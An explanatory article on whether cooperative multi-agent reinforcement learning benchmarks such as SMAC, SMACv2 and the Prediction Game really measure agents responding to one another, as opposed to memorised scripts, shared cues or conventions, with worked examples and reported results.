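# Telling real coordination apart from memorized scripts in multi-agent AI benchmarks

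## What would show that agents respond to one another?

A cooperative multi-agent benchmark is a standard task, usually a game or a simulation, in which several AI agents pursue one goal and share one score. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare learning algorithms, mostly in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. They often treat a high score as evidence that the agents have learned to coordinate. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, because a team can also earn a high return (the sum of its rewards) through shortcuts that the task allows. Their objection concerns construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its users think it measures.

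Labeling an environment "cooperative" does not show that its agents respond to one another. Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) point out in *Certifying cooperation* that researchers apply the label to any environment with a shared reward, which does not necessarily require the agents to help one another. For example, two cleaners working on different floors could share a bonus without ever meeting.

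### The standard model and the main benchmarks

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. The usual mathematical model of a team of agents is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has a set of agents, a set of world states, and sets of possible actions and observations for each agent. At each time step, every agent receives its own observation, which may reveal only part of the state, and all agents act at once. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state s and the joint action a. A reward function R(s, a) gives the whole team a single numerical reward. The aim is to find a joint policy π, one policy per agent, that maximises the expected return J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

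To act well in the general case, an agent would have to estimate both the hidden state and what its teammates are about to do. No efficient algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP exactly, but Tessera and colleagues stress that a particular benchmark can be far easier than the worst case.

In most research, the agents are trained together. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use every agent's observations, and even the full state, during training. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. This is convenient in a simulator, but it also gives the agents ample opportunity to adapt to one another's quirks.

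Whether a test can show that agents respond to one another depends on who plays with whom. In self-play, an agent plays with the partners it trained with. In cross-play, it plays with partners from a separate training run or another source. If training run A produces the pair (A₁, A₂) and run B produces (B₁, B₂), self-play measures the score J(A₁, A₂) and cross-play measures J(A₁, B₂). The aim of zero-shot coordination is to do well with a partner the agent has never trained with.

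Six benchmarks or families of benchmarks recur in this literature. The software library *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) provides fast versions of several.

- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) gives each agent control of one army unit in a battle against the game's built-in AI; SMAX is an imitation that runs without the game engine.
- The Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE) are flat worlds with simple physics, where agents move, send messages and deal with fixed landmarks.
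- Overcooked is a kitchen on a grid, where cooks fill pots, fetch dishes and deliver soups for a shared reward.
- Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints.
- MaBrax divides a simulated robot's body among several agents, which must make it move forward.
- Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar co-players. The second version, by Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), *Melting Pot 2.0*, has over 50 worlds and over 250 scenarios, most of them with partly conflicting interests.

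### Response as the result of an intervention

Agent B responds to agent A if a change in A's behaviour causes a change in B's. The direct way to test for this is to change what A does, hold the rest fixed, and see whether B's actions change.

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) measure how much agent A's action changes what agent B is likely to do next. They compute the probabilities of B's next action given what A actually did, then recompute them for other actions A could have taken in the same situation. Averaging these probabilities over A's possible actions, weighted by how likely A was to take each one, gives B's behaviour as it would be if B took no account of A. A's influence is the distance between that average and B's actual probabilities. The researchers rewarded agents for having this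 influence, and in one game an agent learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple. A neighbour that could not see the apple changed its plans when it saw the agent move.

This measure is closely related to mutual information, which is the average number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. Jaques and colleagues showed that their bonus, averaged over many samples, estimates the mutual information between the two agents' actions given the situation. Accounting for the situation matters because agents can behave in related ways without responding to each other. For example, two drivers who obey the same traffic light will have high mutual information between their actions if the analysis leaves out the light. Forcing one driver to brake would not change what the other does, which would show that the other was responding to the light.

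Messages between agents can mislead in the same way. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained agents on simple games with a message channel and found a case in which the messages carried information about the sender's next move but didn't affect the other agent. Anyone comparing the messages with the moves would have thought the agents were communicating. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend changing the message and measuring what the listener does.

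To test whether B responds to A, the experimenter should change A's action, hold the starting situation, the policies and any random draws fixed, and let the consequences play out over the rest of the task. B can respond to A without seeing A. For example, a cook who picks up an onion from a counter may be responding to the colleague who left it there. A test that looks only at B's next action can miss a reaction that comes ten steps later.

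The size of an effect also doesn't show whether it helped. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that one agent can influence another in non-cooperative ways. Molinghen and colleagues note that a small effect may mean either that the task needed no cooperation or that the team failed to cooperate where it should have.

### Other causes of a good joint score

The simplest alternative to agents responding to one another is that each follows a script. An open-loop policy receives only the time step and the agent's identity, so it replays a fixed sequence of actions, while a closed-loop policy uses observations of the task. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) explains when a script is enough. If the starting state is always the same and transitions are not random, each sequence of joint actions leads to one sequence of states. The best sequence of actions can then be found in advance, and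 each agent needs only its own part of it. StarCraft comes close enough to these conditions that open-loop teams won a good share of battles in many SMAC scenarios.

Agents with closed-loop policies can also work together without responding to one another, if they follow a shared cue. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) observe in *OvercookedV2* that when every agent sees the full state, each can work out a best joint plan from that state and carry out its own part. The agents will look well synchronised, but whether they are responding to one another depends on what is in the state. A partner has no effect on a clock or a random light, but may have half-filled a pot.

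A convention is an arbitrary pattern of joint behaviour that works only if the partner follows it too. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 described conventions as regularities that solve a coordination problem and, as *Convention for One Thought* (2026) puts it, "could have been otherwise". Shaking hands and bowing both work as greetings, provided the group settles on one. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that learn in self-play to avoid collisions by swerving left or right, whichever training happened to favour. They crash half the time when they meet robots from other training runs.

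Agents can follow a private convention and still respond to one another. In Hanabi, a pair may give a hint some private meaning, and the player who receives it still changes its move because of what its partner did. A poor cross-play score therefore does not show that the original team's agents failed to respond to each other. Agents can also score well in cross-play without responding to each other, as in a lever game from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020). Two players each pull one of ten levers and earn points only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play teams settle on one of the nine and earn the full point, but a player who picks among those nine with a stranger can expect only about 0.11. The paper's other-play method trains an agent with randomly relabelled versions of its partner, and its agents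 choose the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out. They earn 0.9 with strangers trained the same way, though neither player has reacted to anything the other did.

Individual skill is the remaining cause, and it matters most where one agent can do the job alone. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) counted how often one cook's action in Overcooked enabled a later action by the other and moved a soup towards delivery. In a kitchen where either cook could make soup unaided, two self-play teams both scored 120, with average counts of 10.23 and 1.82. When the researchers paired such agents with people, reward and the count were only weakly correlated in that kitchen (0.19), but strongly correlated in a kitchen whose layout forced the cooks to pass things to each other (0.81). However, the count measures reliance, which is not quite the same as response. One script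 could put an onion on the counter at step 12 and another could pick it up at step 20, and the pair would be counted as helping each other.

Partial credit makes individual skill look even more like teamwork. Molinghen and colleagues built grid worlds in which an agent may have to block a laser so that a teammate can pass, and used a formal check to separate layouts that require this help from those that don't. On new layouts that could be solved without help, up to 81% of agents reached an exit on average, and whole teams succeeded in up to 79% of attempts. Where help was necessary, the figures were 29% and 0.4%. A benchmark that gave points for each agent reaching an exit would have shown moderate success on the layouts that required help.

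Low scores are also hard to interpret. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "coordination failure" only when the agents' choices are incompatible, not when one agent plays badly. They acknowledge that total reward cannot distinguish between the two.

### A worked example

Suppose four teams of two agents each play a game of ten rounds. In each round, teammates choose left or right at the same moment and earn 1 point if they match.

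Both agents on the script team have memorised the same list of ten moves. Both agents on the light team watch a lamp that points left or right at random before each move, and they go where it points. Both agents on the always-left team go left on every move. All three teams score 10.

In the follower team, the leader picks a side at random, keeps it for two steps, then picks again. The follower copies the leader's previous move. It always matches on the second step of each pair and matches half the time on the first, so the team's average score is 5 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 7.5.

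To test every team with the same partner, we can pair one agent from each of the other teams with that random leader. The list, the lamp and the habit of going left don't help these agents predict the leader's choices, so they match the leader half the time and score 5 on average.

| Team | Score in self-play | Score with the random leader | Does changing one agent's move change the other's later moves? |
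|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 10 | 5 | No |
| Light | 10 | 5 | No |
| Always left | 10 | 5 | No |
| Follower | 7.5 | 7.5 | Yes, the follower's |

Here, the teams that score highest in self-play are those whose agents do not respond to one another, and changing the partner reverses the ranking. The follower's average of 7.5 is the highest possible with this leader, because no agent can predict a fresh random choice. The follower scores lower in self-play because its partner there is less predictable.

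Intervening on one agent's moves correctly shows whether its partner responds, without replacing either agent. If an experimenter forces the leader to go right at step 4 instead of left, the follower goes right at step 5. If the experimenter does the same to one member of the script team, the other continues with its scripted moves. Mutual information between simultaneous moves is a worse test. It is one bit per step for the light team and averages half a bit for the follower team, so it would rank a team whose members don't respond to each other above one in which the follower responds to the leader.

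The follower also does badly with some partners. With an agent that alternates between left and right, it is always one move behind and averages half a point out of ten, while the always-left agent would score 5. An agent can respond to its partner and still respond badly, because responding only means that the partner's behaviour affects its own.

### Why the cause matters

A team that scores well by following a script has learned what works for one task and one set of partners. If the starting positions change, or a person who does things in a different order replaces a teammate, the team takes the same actions at the wrong time. Gessler and colleagues list three possible causes of a drop in score after a change of partner: the agents may have trained poorly, they may fail in situations they never met in training, or their conventions may be incompatible. They consider only the last a true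 coordination problem.

The distinction also matters when agents are suspected of collusion, meaning coordination that harms others. Collusion often first appears as matching behaviour, but matching behaviour is not by itself evidence of collusion. Two sellers' pricing programs may raise their prices on the same morning because both read the same wholesale price, or because they are copies of one program given the same data. An investigator who could change one seller's price and watch the other's would learn whether either program responds to its rival. A response would not prove collusion, however, because ordinary competitors also respond to each other's prices.

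## Can a fixed action sequence win the StarCraft benchmark?

Open-loop teams, which act without using their observations, can win on many SMAC maps. Yet *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, describes its scenarios as requiring "rich cooperative behaviours under partial observability". SMAC keeps the battles from StarCraft II, where players steer individual units, but leaves out the economy they run in the full game. Each agent sees only a limited area around its unit.

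SMAC has 14 maps. The two armies are identical on some maps, and the enemy has extra units on others. A few maps require a particular trick. On `corridor`, for example, six zealots (sturdy close-range fighters) must block a narrow passage to hold off 24 zerglings (small, fast attackers). By 2022 the best algorithms won nearly every battle on most maps. Ellis and colleagues tested whether the agents needed to observe the battlefield at all.

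### Why a script is enough when nothing is random

Suppose that every battle starts in the same state s₀, and that the current state and the joint action fully determine the next state: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). Suppose also that a battle lasts at most H steps and that each agent has a finite number of actions. Then no team can do better than the best fixed script.

1. Choose any sequence of joint actions a = (a₀, a₁, …). Because the start is fixed and f involves no chance, this sequence always leads to the same states and earns the same return, G(a).
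2. There are finitely many sequences, so at least one of them has the highest return. Call that return G*.
3. Now take any other joint policy π. It may use observations, memory or random choices. In each battle it still ends up producing some sequence of joint actions, and it earns that sequence's return. Its expected return is therefore an average over sequences, J(π) = Σ P(a) G(a), where P(a) is the probability that π produces the sequence a.
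4. An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, so J(π) ≤ G*.
5. The best sequence splits into one list of actions per agent, which is all that an open-loop team needs. Such a team can therefore earn G*.

Two agents with two actions each have four joint actions per step, so there are 4³ = 64 possible sequences over three steps. If a policy produces a sequence worth 10 points in 70% of games and one worth 6 points in the other 30%, it averages 8.8 points. Replaying the better sequence every time scores 10.

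The proof doesn't include a method for finding the best sequence. On the map `2s3z`, each of five agents chooses among 11 actions at every step, which gives about 10²⁶⁰ sequences over 50 steps. Nobody can check them all, so a learning algorithm has to search for a good one.

### How random starts defeat a script

Suppose there are k equally likely starts, each with its own winning sequence that fails from every other start. A script is a single sequence, so it can win from at most one start. Its win rate is therefore at most 1/k, which is 50% with two starts, 10% with ten and 1% with a hundred. A team that can tell the starts apart and play the matching sequence wins every time.

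Adding more starts helps only if they call for different actions. If one sequence wins from m of the k starts, a team that replays it wins m/k of its battles. For example, if a simple forward charge wins from 80 of 100 starts, replaying it wins 80% of battles.

SMAC had hardly any such variety, because the types of unit and their starting positions were always the same. The enemy added little. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduced a lightweight substitute for the benchmark, questioned whether StarCraft's built-in AI was directing the enemy units. It compared different difficulty levels of the AI on three maps, with the random seed held constant and the agents acting at random. The agents' rewards were identical to at least ten decimal places. The paper then tried removing the AI player altogether, and concluded that this player never gives an order in SMAC and that the enemy units follow one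 command in the map file, which sends them towards a fixed point to attack. An enemy that always follows the same rule is part of the function f in the proof.

### Training agents with only a clock

SMAC isn't perfectly deterministic, so Ellis and colleagues measured how well scripts do in practice. They used MAPPO and QMIX, two of the strongest algorithms on the benchmark. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) adjusts each agent's action probabilities in small steps, guided by a shared "critic" that has access to the full state during training. QMIX learns to estimate the value of each agent's actions and combines these estimates into one for the team, with a restriction that ensures the team's estimate is highest when every agent picks its own highest-valued action.

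The researchers trained closed-loop agents on the usual SMAC observations plus the time step. The open-loop agents received no description of their allies or enemies, although the learning algorithm could still use the full state during training. The researchers ran MAPPO first, then tried open-loop QMIX on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

The open-loop MAPPO team did as well as the closed-loop one on `2s3z`, `3s5z`, `1c3s5z` and `bane_vs_bane`. (These names describe the armies. On `2s3z`, each side has two stalkers and three zealots.) On `8m_vs_9m` and `27m_vs_30m`, where marines face a larger group of marines, the open-loop team won often, but the closed-loop team won considerably more. On `2c_vs_64zg`, where two colossi (large walking machines) face 64 zerglings, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing useful, but open-loop QMIX did well. Open-loop QMIX also did well with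 the mixed army on `MMM2`. Neither algorithm learned a good script on `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, `corridor`, `6h_vs_8z` or `5m_vs_6m`.

A win by an open-loop team shows that a script is enough on that map, but a loss doesn't rule out a winning script, because the algorithm may have failed to find it. For example, anyone who had tried only MAPPO on `2c_vs_64zg` would have wrongly concluded that the agents had to look at the battlefield. The four maps where both algorithms failed may need closed-loop play, or their scripts may be hard to find.

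The open-loop agents also had a little more help than a true script would have. SMAC gives each agent a list of permitted actions, which includes an attack on an enemy only when that enemy is within range. Ellis and colleagues mention in their appendix that the open-loop MAPPO agents kept this list. An agent could therefore learn to prefer certain attacks at each time step and leave the list to rule out the impossible ones, so that its action depended slightly on where the enemies were. The experiment doesn't show how much the agents gained from this, and a literal script might do somewhat worse. (Taking away the time step as well would produce a blind agent, which could not even keep its place in a script.)

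### Predicting a battle's value from the clock

Although a script can win on a map, ordinary closed-loop teams may not have been following one, so Ellis and colleagues examined what trained QMIX teams relied on. QMIX's joint Q-value is its estimate of the reward still to come, given the situation and the team's actions. If the time step alone can predict this value, what the agents see adds little to it, and the task is hardly decentralised, since every agent knows the time step.

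The researchers trained three QMIX teams on each of nine maps and recorded their battles, using 8,192 battles from each team for training and 4,096 for evaluation. They then trained a new network of the same design to reproduce the original Q-values with some features of the observations and the state set to zero. The conditions ranged from hiding every feature to hiding none, which served as a control because even a network with all the information makes some errors.

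The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error as a percentage of the average Q-value for the eight maps on which Ellis and colleagues also discuss open-loop results. The ninth map, `3s_vs_5z`, had the smallest error when everything was hidden, at 3.7%.

| Map | Result of open-loop training | Error with everything hidden | Error with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| `27m_vs_30m` | Won often, but less than closed-loop | 5.1% | 3.6% |
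| `8m_vs_9m` | Won often, but less than closed-loop | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| `2c_vs_64zg` | QMIX did well, MAPPO did not | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| `corridor` | No good script found | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| `MMM2` | QMIX did well | 8% | 3.8% |
| `3s5z_vs_3s6z` | No good script found | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| `6h_vs_8z` | No good script found | 12% | 5.2% |
| `5m_vs_6m` | No good script found | 21% | 14% |

The two experiments broadly agree, since the three largest errors are on maps where neither algorithm found a good script. However, on `corridor` and `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, the timestep predicts the Q-value fairly well even though open-loop training failed. One likely reason is that, knowing only the timestep, it is easier to predict the remaining reward than to choose the right action.

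The error is also hard to judge without knowing how much the values of good and bad actions differ. On `corridor`, the typical error was 0.55 and the average Q-value was 7.0. If, for example, the best action's Q-value is only 0.3 higher than the second best's, an error of 0.55 is large enough to hide the difference. The masking experiment is therefore weaker evidence than an actual win by an open-loop team.

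### SMACv2: new teams and new positions in every battle

Ellis and colleagues redesigned the benchmark as SMACv2, in which agents no longer know in advance what kind of unit they will control or where it will start. It has 15 scenarios, five for each of StarCraft's three races (Terran, Zerg and Protoss). Three of the five have equal armies of 5, 10 or 20 units, and in the other two, 10 allies face 11 enemies or 20 face 23.

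The program draws a new team before each battle. Each race has two common unit types, each drawn 45% of the time, and one special type, drawn 10% of the time. The special types are a healer that can't attack, a unit that blows itself up, and the powerful colossus. They are rare because they can dominate battles. For example, in battles with many exploding units, agents learned to spread out and hide in the corners so that the enemy might blow itself up. When the armies are the same size, both sides get the same types of unit. If the draws are independent, there are 21 possible five-unit teams, and the two most common each appear in only about 18% of battles.

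The program also randomises starting positions. In some battles it scatters the allies on one side of the map and places the enemies in mirrored positions on the other. In others it puts the allies in the centre and surrounds them with enemies along the four diagonals.

Finally, SMACv2 changes the distances at which units can see and attack. SMAC used the same distances for every unit type, so a short-range unit could choose to attack a distant target and would then walk up to it. SMACv2 uses the real ranges from StarCraft, with a minimum attack range of 2 because close-range attacks were otherwise too difficult to use. It draws unit types with the same probabilities in training and testing, so the test battles are new but similar to the training battles.

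Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO and two related algorithms for 10 million steps each, with three random seeds. They also trained an open-loop version of MAPPO, which failed to learn a good policy on any map, including those where QMIX and MAPPO won often. It differed from ordinary MAPPO only in its inputs, so it presumably kept the list of permitted actions. If so, having that list was not enough to win these battles.

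The closed-loop algorithms had roughly even win rates when the armies were the same size and very low ones when the enemy had extra units, particularly with 20 against 23. All of them did worst in the Zerg scenarios. MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training ended, so these results don't show the best it could do.

In the masking experiment, hiding everything also raised the error more than it did on any SMAC map. The error with everything hidden was 17.9% of the average Q-value for five-unit Protoss teams, 24.3% for Terran and 33% for Zerg. These errors were 11.9 to 17.6 percentage points higher than with nothing hidden, compared with an increase of at most 7.3 points on SMAC maps.

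Ellis and colleagues then undid the changes one at a time. Without random starting positions, MAPPO won close to 100% of battles. Restricting the teams to one common type of unit also made a large difference, while restoring the old ranges made only a small one. Agents without memory did worse than those with it, but still learned reasonable policies. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty in SMACv2 is coping with a wide variety of battles. These runs all used closed-loop MAPPO, so they show what makes the battles hard but not which of the changes would be enough to defeat a script.

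### When only one agent can see an enemy

Random starts force a team to observe, but each agent may still see everything it needs. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful when one agent sees something that matters for another agent's choices and that the other agent can't work out from its own observations. For example, a passenger may see a cyclist in the driver's blind spot. SMAC had little of this kind of partial observability. The two armies started close together and units could see further than they could shoot, so each unit could advance and fire at any enemy it saw.

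The extended partial observability challenge, an addition to SMACv2, hides enemies from some of the agents. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. For every other agent, the program makes one random draw that succeeds with probability p. An agent that fails the draw cannot see that enemy for the rest of the battle, even at close range, unless the first spotter dies. In that case, the next agent to come within range takes over the role, and the program draws again for the others. At p = 1, every agent sees normally. At p = 0, the recommended setting, only one agent at a time can see each enemy.

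At first, this made little difference to win rates. Ellis and colleagues attribute the small effect to the list of permitted actions, which still showed whether an agent could attack an enemy it could not see. They believe that agents learned to give attacks a high priority because the list would block any that were impossible. Agents could then fire at enemies hidden from them without any help from teammates.

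The researchers therefore removed the list, so an agent that attempts an impossible attack does nothing that turn. They also gave the allies six units against five enemies, because in even battles the agents seemed to struggle too much with the basics for their choice of target to matter. The effect then appeared, with QMIX and MAPPO coming close to solving the task in several cases at p = 1 but struggling to achieve even modest win rates at p = 0. Results at p = 0.5 were about as poor as at p = 0.

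An agent that sees fewer enemies will fight worse even if it ignores its teammates, so the lower win rate does not show that the agents communicated, or that poor communication caused the whole drop. Giving the p = 0 team a message channel would show how much of the drop the agents could recover by sharing what they see. Tessera and colleagues point out that the SMACv2 paper does not measure how meaningful the partial observability is.

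### MessySMAC: random openings and noisy sensors

*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) introduced MessySMAC, which keeps the original maps but makes them less predictable. The allies take K random steps before the battle officially begins, and the enemy may ambush them during these steps. MessySMAC also reverses the sign of every value in an agent's observation with probability φ. The main experiments used K = 10 and φ = 15%.

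The random opening is the only one of these two changes that can make the task harder for a script. A script ignores observations, so corrupting them doesn't affect it. The proof above also holds for noisy observations, because it places no conditions on what the agents see. Adding noise without the random opening would make the task harder only for closed-loop teams.

As evidence that closed-loop play is needed, Phan and colleagues plot what agents observed in the first five steps of 1,000 battles. On the original maps, the observations from each time step are easy to tell apart, so an agent that knows the time step can roughly predict what it will see. After ten random steps, the starting observations vary far more. This suggests that a script would do badly, though training an open-loop team would test this more directly.

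Ordinary algorithms did worse after the changes. After two million training steps, MAPPO won between 61% and 90% of battles on five of six unmodified maps. On the MessySMAC versions, over 20 runs, it made notable progress only on `2c_vs_64zg`. The researchers' own method, AERIAL, got the best results. It replaces the true state during training with a learned summary of all the agents' memories. Win rates fell for every method tested as either K or φ increased.

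With MessySMAC, researchers can compare the same map with and without randomness. SMACv2 does not allow this because it drops the original maps, but it has more variety, since it changes the armies' composition as well as their positions.

### Recent scores and changing opponents

SMACv2 still separates algorithms that look nearly equal on the old maps. *MAGIC* (2026), which presents a training method based on agents' causal influence on one another, reports win rates over five seeds. On `3s5z`, where a script was enough to win, QMIX won 92.4% of battles, MAPPO 94.1% and the new method 97.8%. On the SMACv2 scenario with five Protoss units on each side, they won 36.8%, 47.5% and 66.5%. The QMIX teams recorded for *MASTARS* (2026) also fell short of near-perfect win rates on SMACv2, a result the paper attributes to the benchmark's randomness and difficulty.

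Learning to handle one kind of random battle doesn't always help with another. *MARL-GPT* (2026) includes models that were each trained on a single SMACv2 scenario, with deliberately light training. In five-against-five battles with the race it trained on, the Terran model won 79.0%, the Protoss model 72.4% and the Zerg model 66.0%. The Terran model won 44.0% of Zerg battles and the Zerg model 46.8% of Terran ones, but the Protoss model won under 3% with either of the other races. No script has worked on SMACv2, so these agents must have used their observations in some way, but much of what they learned applied only to particular units.

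Other researchers have varied the opponent. In 2024, Deng and colleagues introduced SMAC-HARD, which lets other programs control the enemy army. SMAC-HARD mixes several scripted opponents, switches between their strategies at random, and allows learning agents to play against each other. *MARPO* (2025) describes it as a response to overfitting, in which agents learn to beat one predictable opponent and then fail against others. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mixed-opponent versions of three original maps, including `2s3z`, where a script had done as well as a full policy.

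The 1/k argument also applies to varied opponents. If an enemy uses one of four equally likely strategies and each requires a different sequence to beat it, a script wins at most 25% of battles. Varying the opponent also forces agents to keep observing for longer than varying the starting position does. Agents can see a new starting position at once, but two opponents may start in the same place and act differently only later. An open-loop run on the mixed-opponent version of `2s3z` would show whether the opponents differ enough to defeat a script.

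*SLICR* (2026) separates the enemy strategies that agents meet in training from those they meet only in testing. Its opponents include scripts, trained teams and the built-in AI at three difficulty levels. *SMAClite* found that changing the difficulty level had no effect on three of the original maps, so it would be worth checking that the three levels behave differently in SMAC-HARD.

### Watching the battle without responding to teammates

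If every script fails, agents must observe something about the task, but they may still not need to respond to one another. Suppose a battle's start is random but everything after it is deterministic. The proof then applies to each start separately, so each start has a best script. If all the agents can recognise the start, they can look once, pick the matching script and ignore everything afterwards. This team has a closed-loop policy and no other team can beat its average score, even though its agents never respond to one another.

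Real SMACv2 teams probably don't play this way. There are too many starts to memorise and no agent sees the whole map, so agents have good reason to keep watching. They may also respond to one another through the task. For example, a unit that always fires at the weakest enemy is responding to the teammates who weakened that enemy. But we can't infer whether this happens from the failure of open-loop teams.

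The masking experiment comes a little closer, because Ellis and colleagues also hid only the information about allies. In the five-unit SMACv2 scenarios, this raised the error in predicting Q-values by 4.2 to 5.0% of the average value. The increase was only 2.2 to 3.1% when they left the allies' latest actions visible, so knowing what teammates had just done improved the predictions. However, a Q-value is a forecast for the whole team, and a team with badly injured members can expect less reward even if no agent changes its actions in response. Measuring the dependence between agents' actions is more informative. Tessera and colleagues did this in their 2026 audit, which included StarCraft-style maps of both the old and the new kind.

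Phan and colleagues also use a much smaller problem, Dec-Tiger, in which the gap between observing and responding is easy to see. Two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. At each step, an agent can either listen, which loses the team 1 point, or open a door. Listening reveals the correct side 85% of the time. If both agents open the same door, the team gains 20 points if it is the safe one and loses 50 if it is the tiger's. If they open different doors, the team loses 100. If only one agent opens a door, the team gains 9 if it is safe and loses 101 if it is the tiger's. Opening any door ends the game.

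With four steps, the best script has both agents listen every time and scores −8. Opening the same door immediately averages (20 − 50) / 2 = −15, and the other scripts are worse. The best closed-loop team averages 4.8, because its agents use what they hear to decide whether to open a door and which one. Observing the task therefore adds 12.8 points. But neither agent can respond to the other, because each hears only the tiger, and no moves remain once either opens a door.

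Dec-Tiger also shows that training can produce a script even when a script is a poor choice. The standard algorithms that Phan and colleagues tested learned to open the same door at once, whatever they had heard, and averaged about −15. A simplified version of AERIAL usually listened for all four steps. Only the full version did clearly better than the best script, with an average of about zero.

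### The skill that a script can contain

A script learned in SMAC may still contain skilled joint tactics, such as focused fire, in which several units attack the same enemy until it dies and then move on to the next. Suppose five units face five enemies with 50 health each, each unit does 10 damage per step, and each enemy fires once per step. If every unit attacks a different enemy, all five enemies survive until the end of the fifth step and fire 25 shots in total. If the units all attack one enemy at a time, an enemy dies at every step and the enemies fire only 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 shots. A script that lists the targets in order achieves this full reduction.

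To find such a script, an algorithm has to learn that an attack is worth more when four teammates choose the same target, and to adjust each agent's actions to fit the others'. Ellis and colleagues accept that SMAC may require action sequences that are difficult to discover, and give focused fire as an example. Algorithms also differ in how well they find these sequences, as they did on `2c_vs_64zg`, so SMAC can still be useful for comparing how well they find a joint plan during training.

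It is much less useful for predicting what the team will do when something goes wrong. Suppose one of the five units dies before it can fire. The remaining four do 40 damage per step, so the first enemy survives with 10 health. A team following the script still moves on to the next target, and after five steps it has injured every enemy without killing any. A team whose agents respond to the loss keeps firing at the first enemy until it dies.

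## Can agents score well without observing anything?

Blind agents get even less information than the open-loop StarCraft teams, because they don't know the time step either. They learn only from the reward. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) gave blind agents a task that seems to require close attention to teammates. The blind agents scored nearly as well as agents that received observations.

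A blind agent without memory has the same information at every step, so it always chooses among its actions with the same probabilities. A blind agent with a recurrent network has a memory that can change at each step even without observations, so in principle it could learn to count steps and play out a script.

### The Prediction Game

Tessera and colleagues designed a small task called the Prediction Game, which they ran with four agents. Each step works as follows:

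1. Each agent sees what its two neighbours did in the previous step. It does not see the remaining teammate.
2. Each agent chooses an action and, at the same moment, predicts the actions of the other three.
3. All four agents receive the same reward, which depends on how accurate the predictions were.

The reward is R = (1/(N − 1)) Σᵢ 1[pᵢ = a₋ᵢ], where N is the number of agents, pᵢ is agent i's list of predictions, and a₋ᵢ is the list of actions the others took. 1[…] equals 1 if the two lists match and 0 if they don't. An agent's action has no effect except that others see it and try to predict it. The paper presents this as a game that agents can win only by modelling one another.

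The researchers trained teams with independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), which resembles MAPPO except that each agent has its own critic instead of a shared one. They trained teams with and without memory, and with and without observations, using 10 random seeds for each. They then replaced two agents in each trained team with partners that follow a fixed policy.

| Type of agent | Score with training partners | Score after replacing two partners |
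|---|---|---|
| Memory and observations | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory only (blind) | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Neither (blind) | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Even agents with neither memory nor observations came within 8% of the best score when playing with their training partners. Observations helped a little, adding 0.36 points for agents without memory and 1.03 points for agents with it. Among agents without observations, those with memory scored slightly worse than those without, so counting steps evidently does not explain how they scored so well.

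### How blind agents predict each other

Agents that observe nothing can succeed because the team itself produces the actions it has to predict. Four friends who have to guess one another's lunch orders will be right every day, without looking at anyone's plate, if each always orders the same dish.

Suppose a blind agent plays each action a with probability p(a), and a teammate independently predicts a with probability q(a). The prediction is correct with probability Σ p(a)q(a), which can't be higher than the probability of the agent's most likely action. It reaches 1 when the agent always plays one action and the teammate always predicts it, so a blind team can earn the maximum reward.

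Learning from reward can lead agents to such habits without any plan. If one agent happens to play action 2 in 40% of steps early in training and each of three other actions in 20%, its teammates do best by always predicting 2, which is correct 40% of the time. The agent then gets more reward by playing 2 more often, which makes the prediction more accurate. Any of the four actions could have become the agent's habit in this way, so a team of four has 4⁴ = 256 equally good sets of habits, and whichever set it settles on is a convention.

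The agents that could see also stuck to particular patterns of actions over 1,000 test episodes. Tessera and colleagues estimated the mutual information between these agents' observations and actions, which was low compared with a maximum of 8. That maximum is consistent with one action and three predictions with four options each, which allow 256 combinations, or 8 bits. The mutual information between the agents' memory and their actions was also low.

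However, low mutual information is weak evidence that an agent would ignore a change. If a teammate always plays action 2, observations of that teammate never vary and so carry no information, even for an agent that would react immediately if the teammate played action 3.

### Replacing two of the partners

The replacement test changes the teammates' behaviour by swapping in partners that repeat an action for a few steps, then move on to the next in a cycle. All four types of agent dropped to between about 4 and 5 points, and agents with observations did no better overall than those without. Agents with both memory and observations could have watched the new partners and worked out their cycles, but they averaged 4.80, barely above the 4.62 for agents with neither, and the confidence intervals overlap. The agents had little reason during training to learn how to use a surprising observation.

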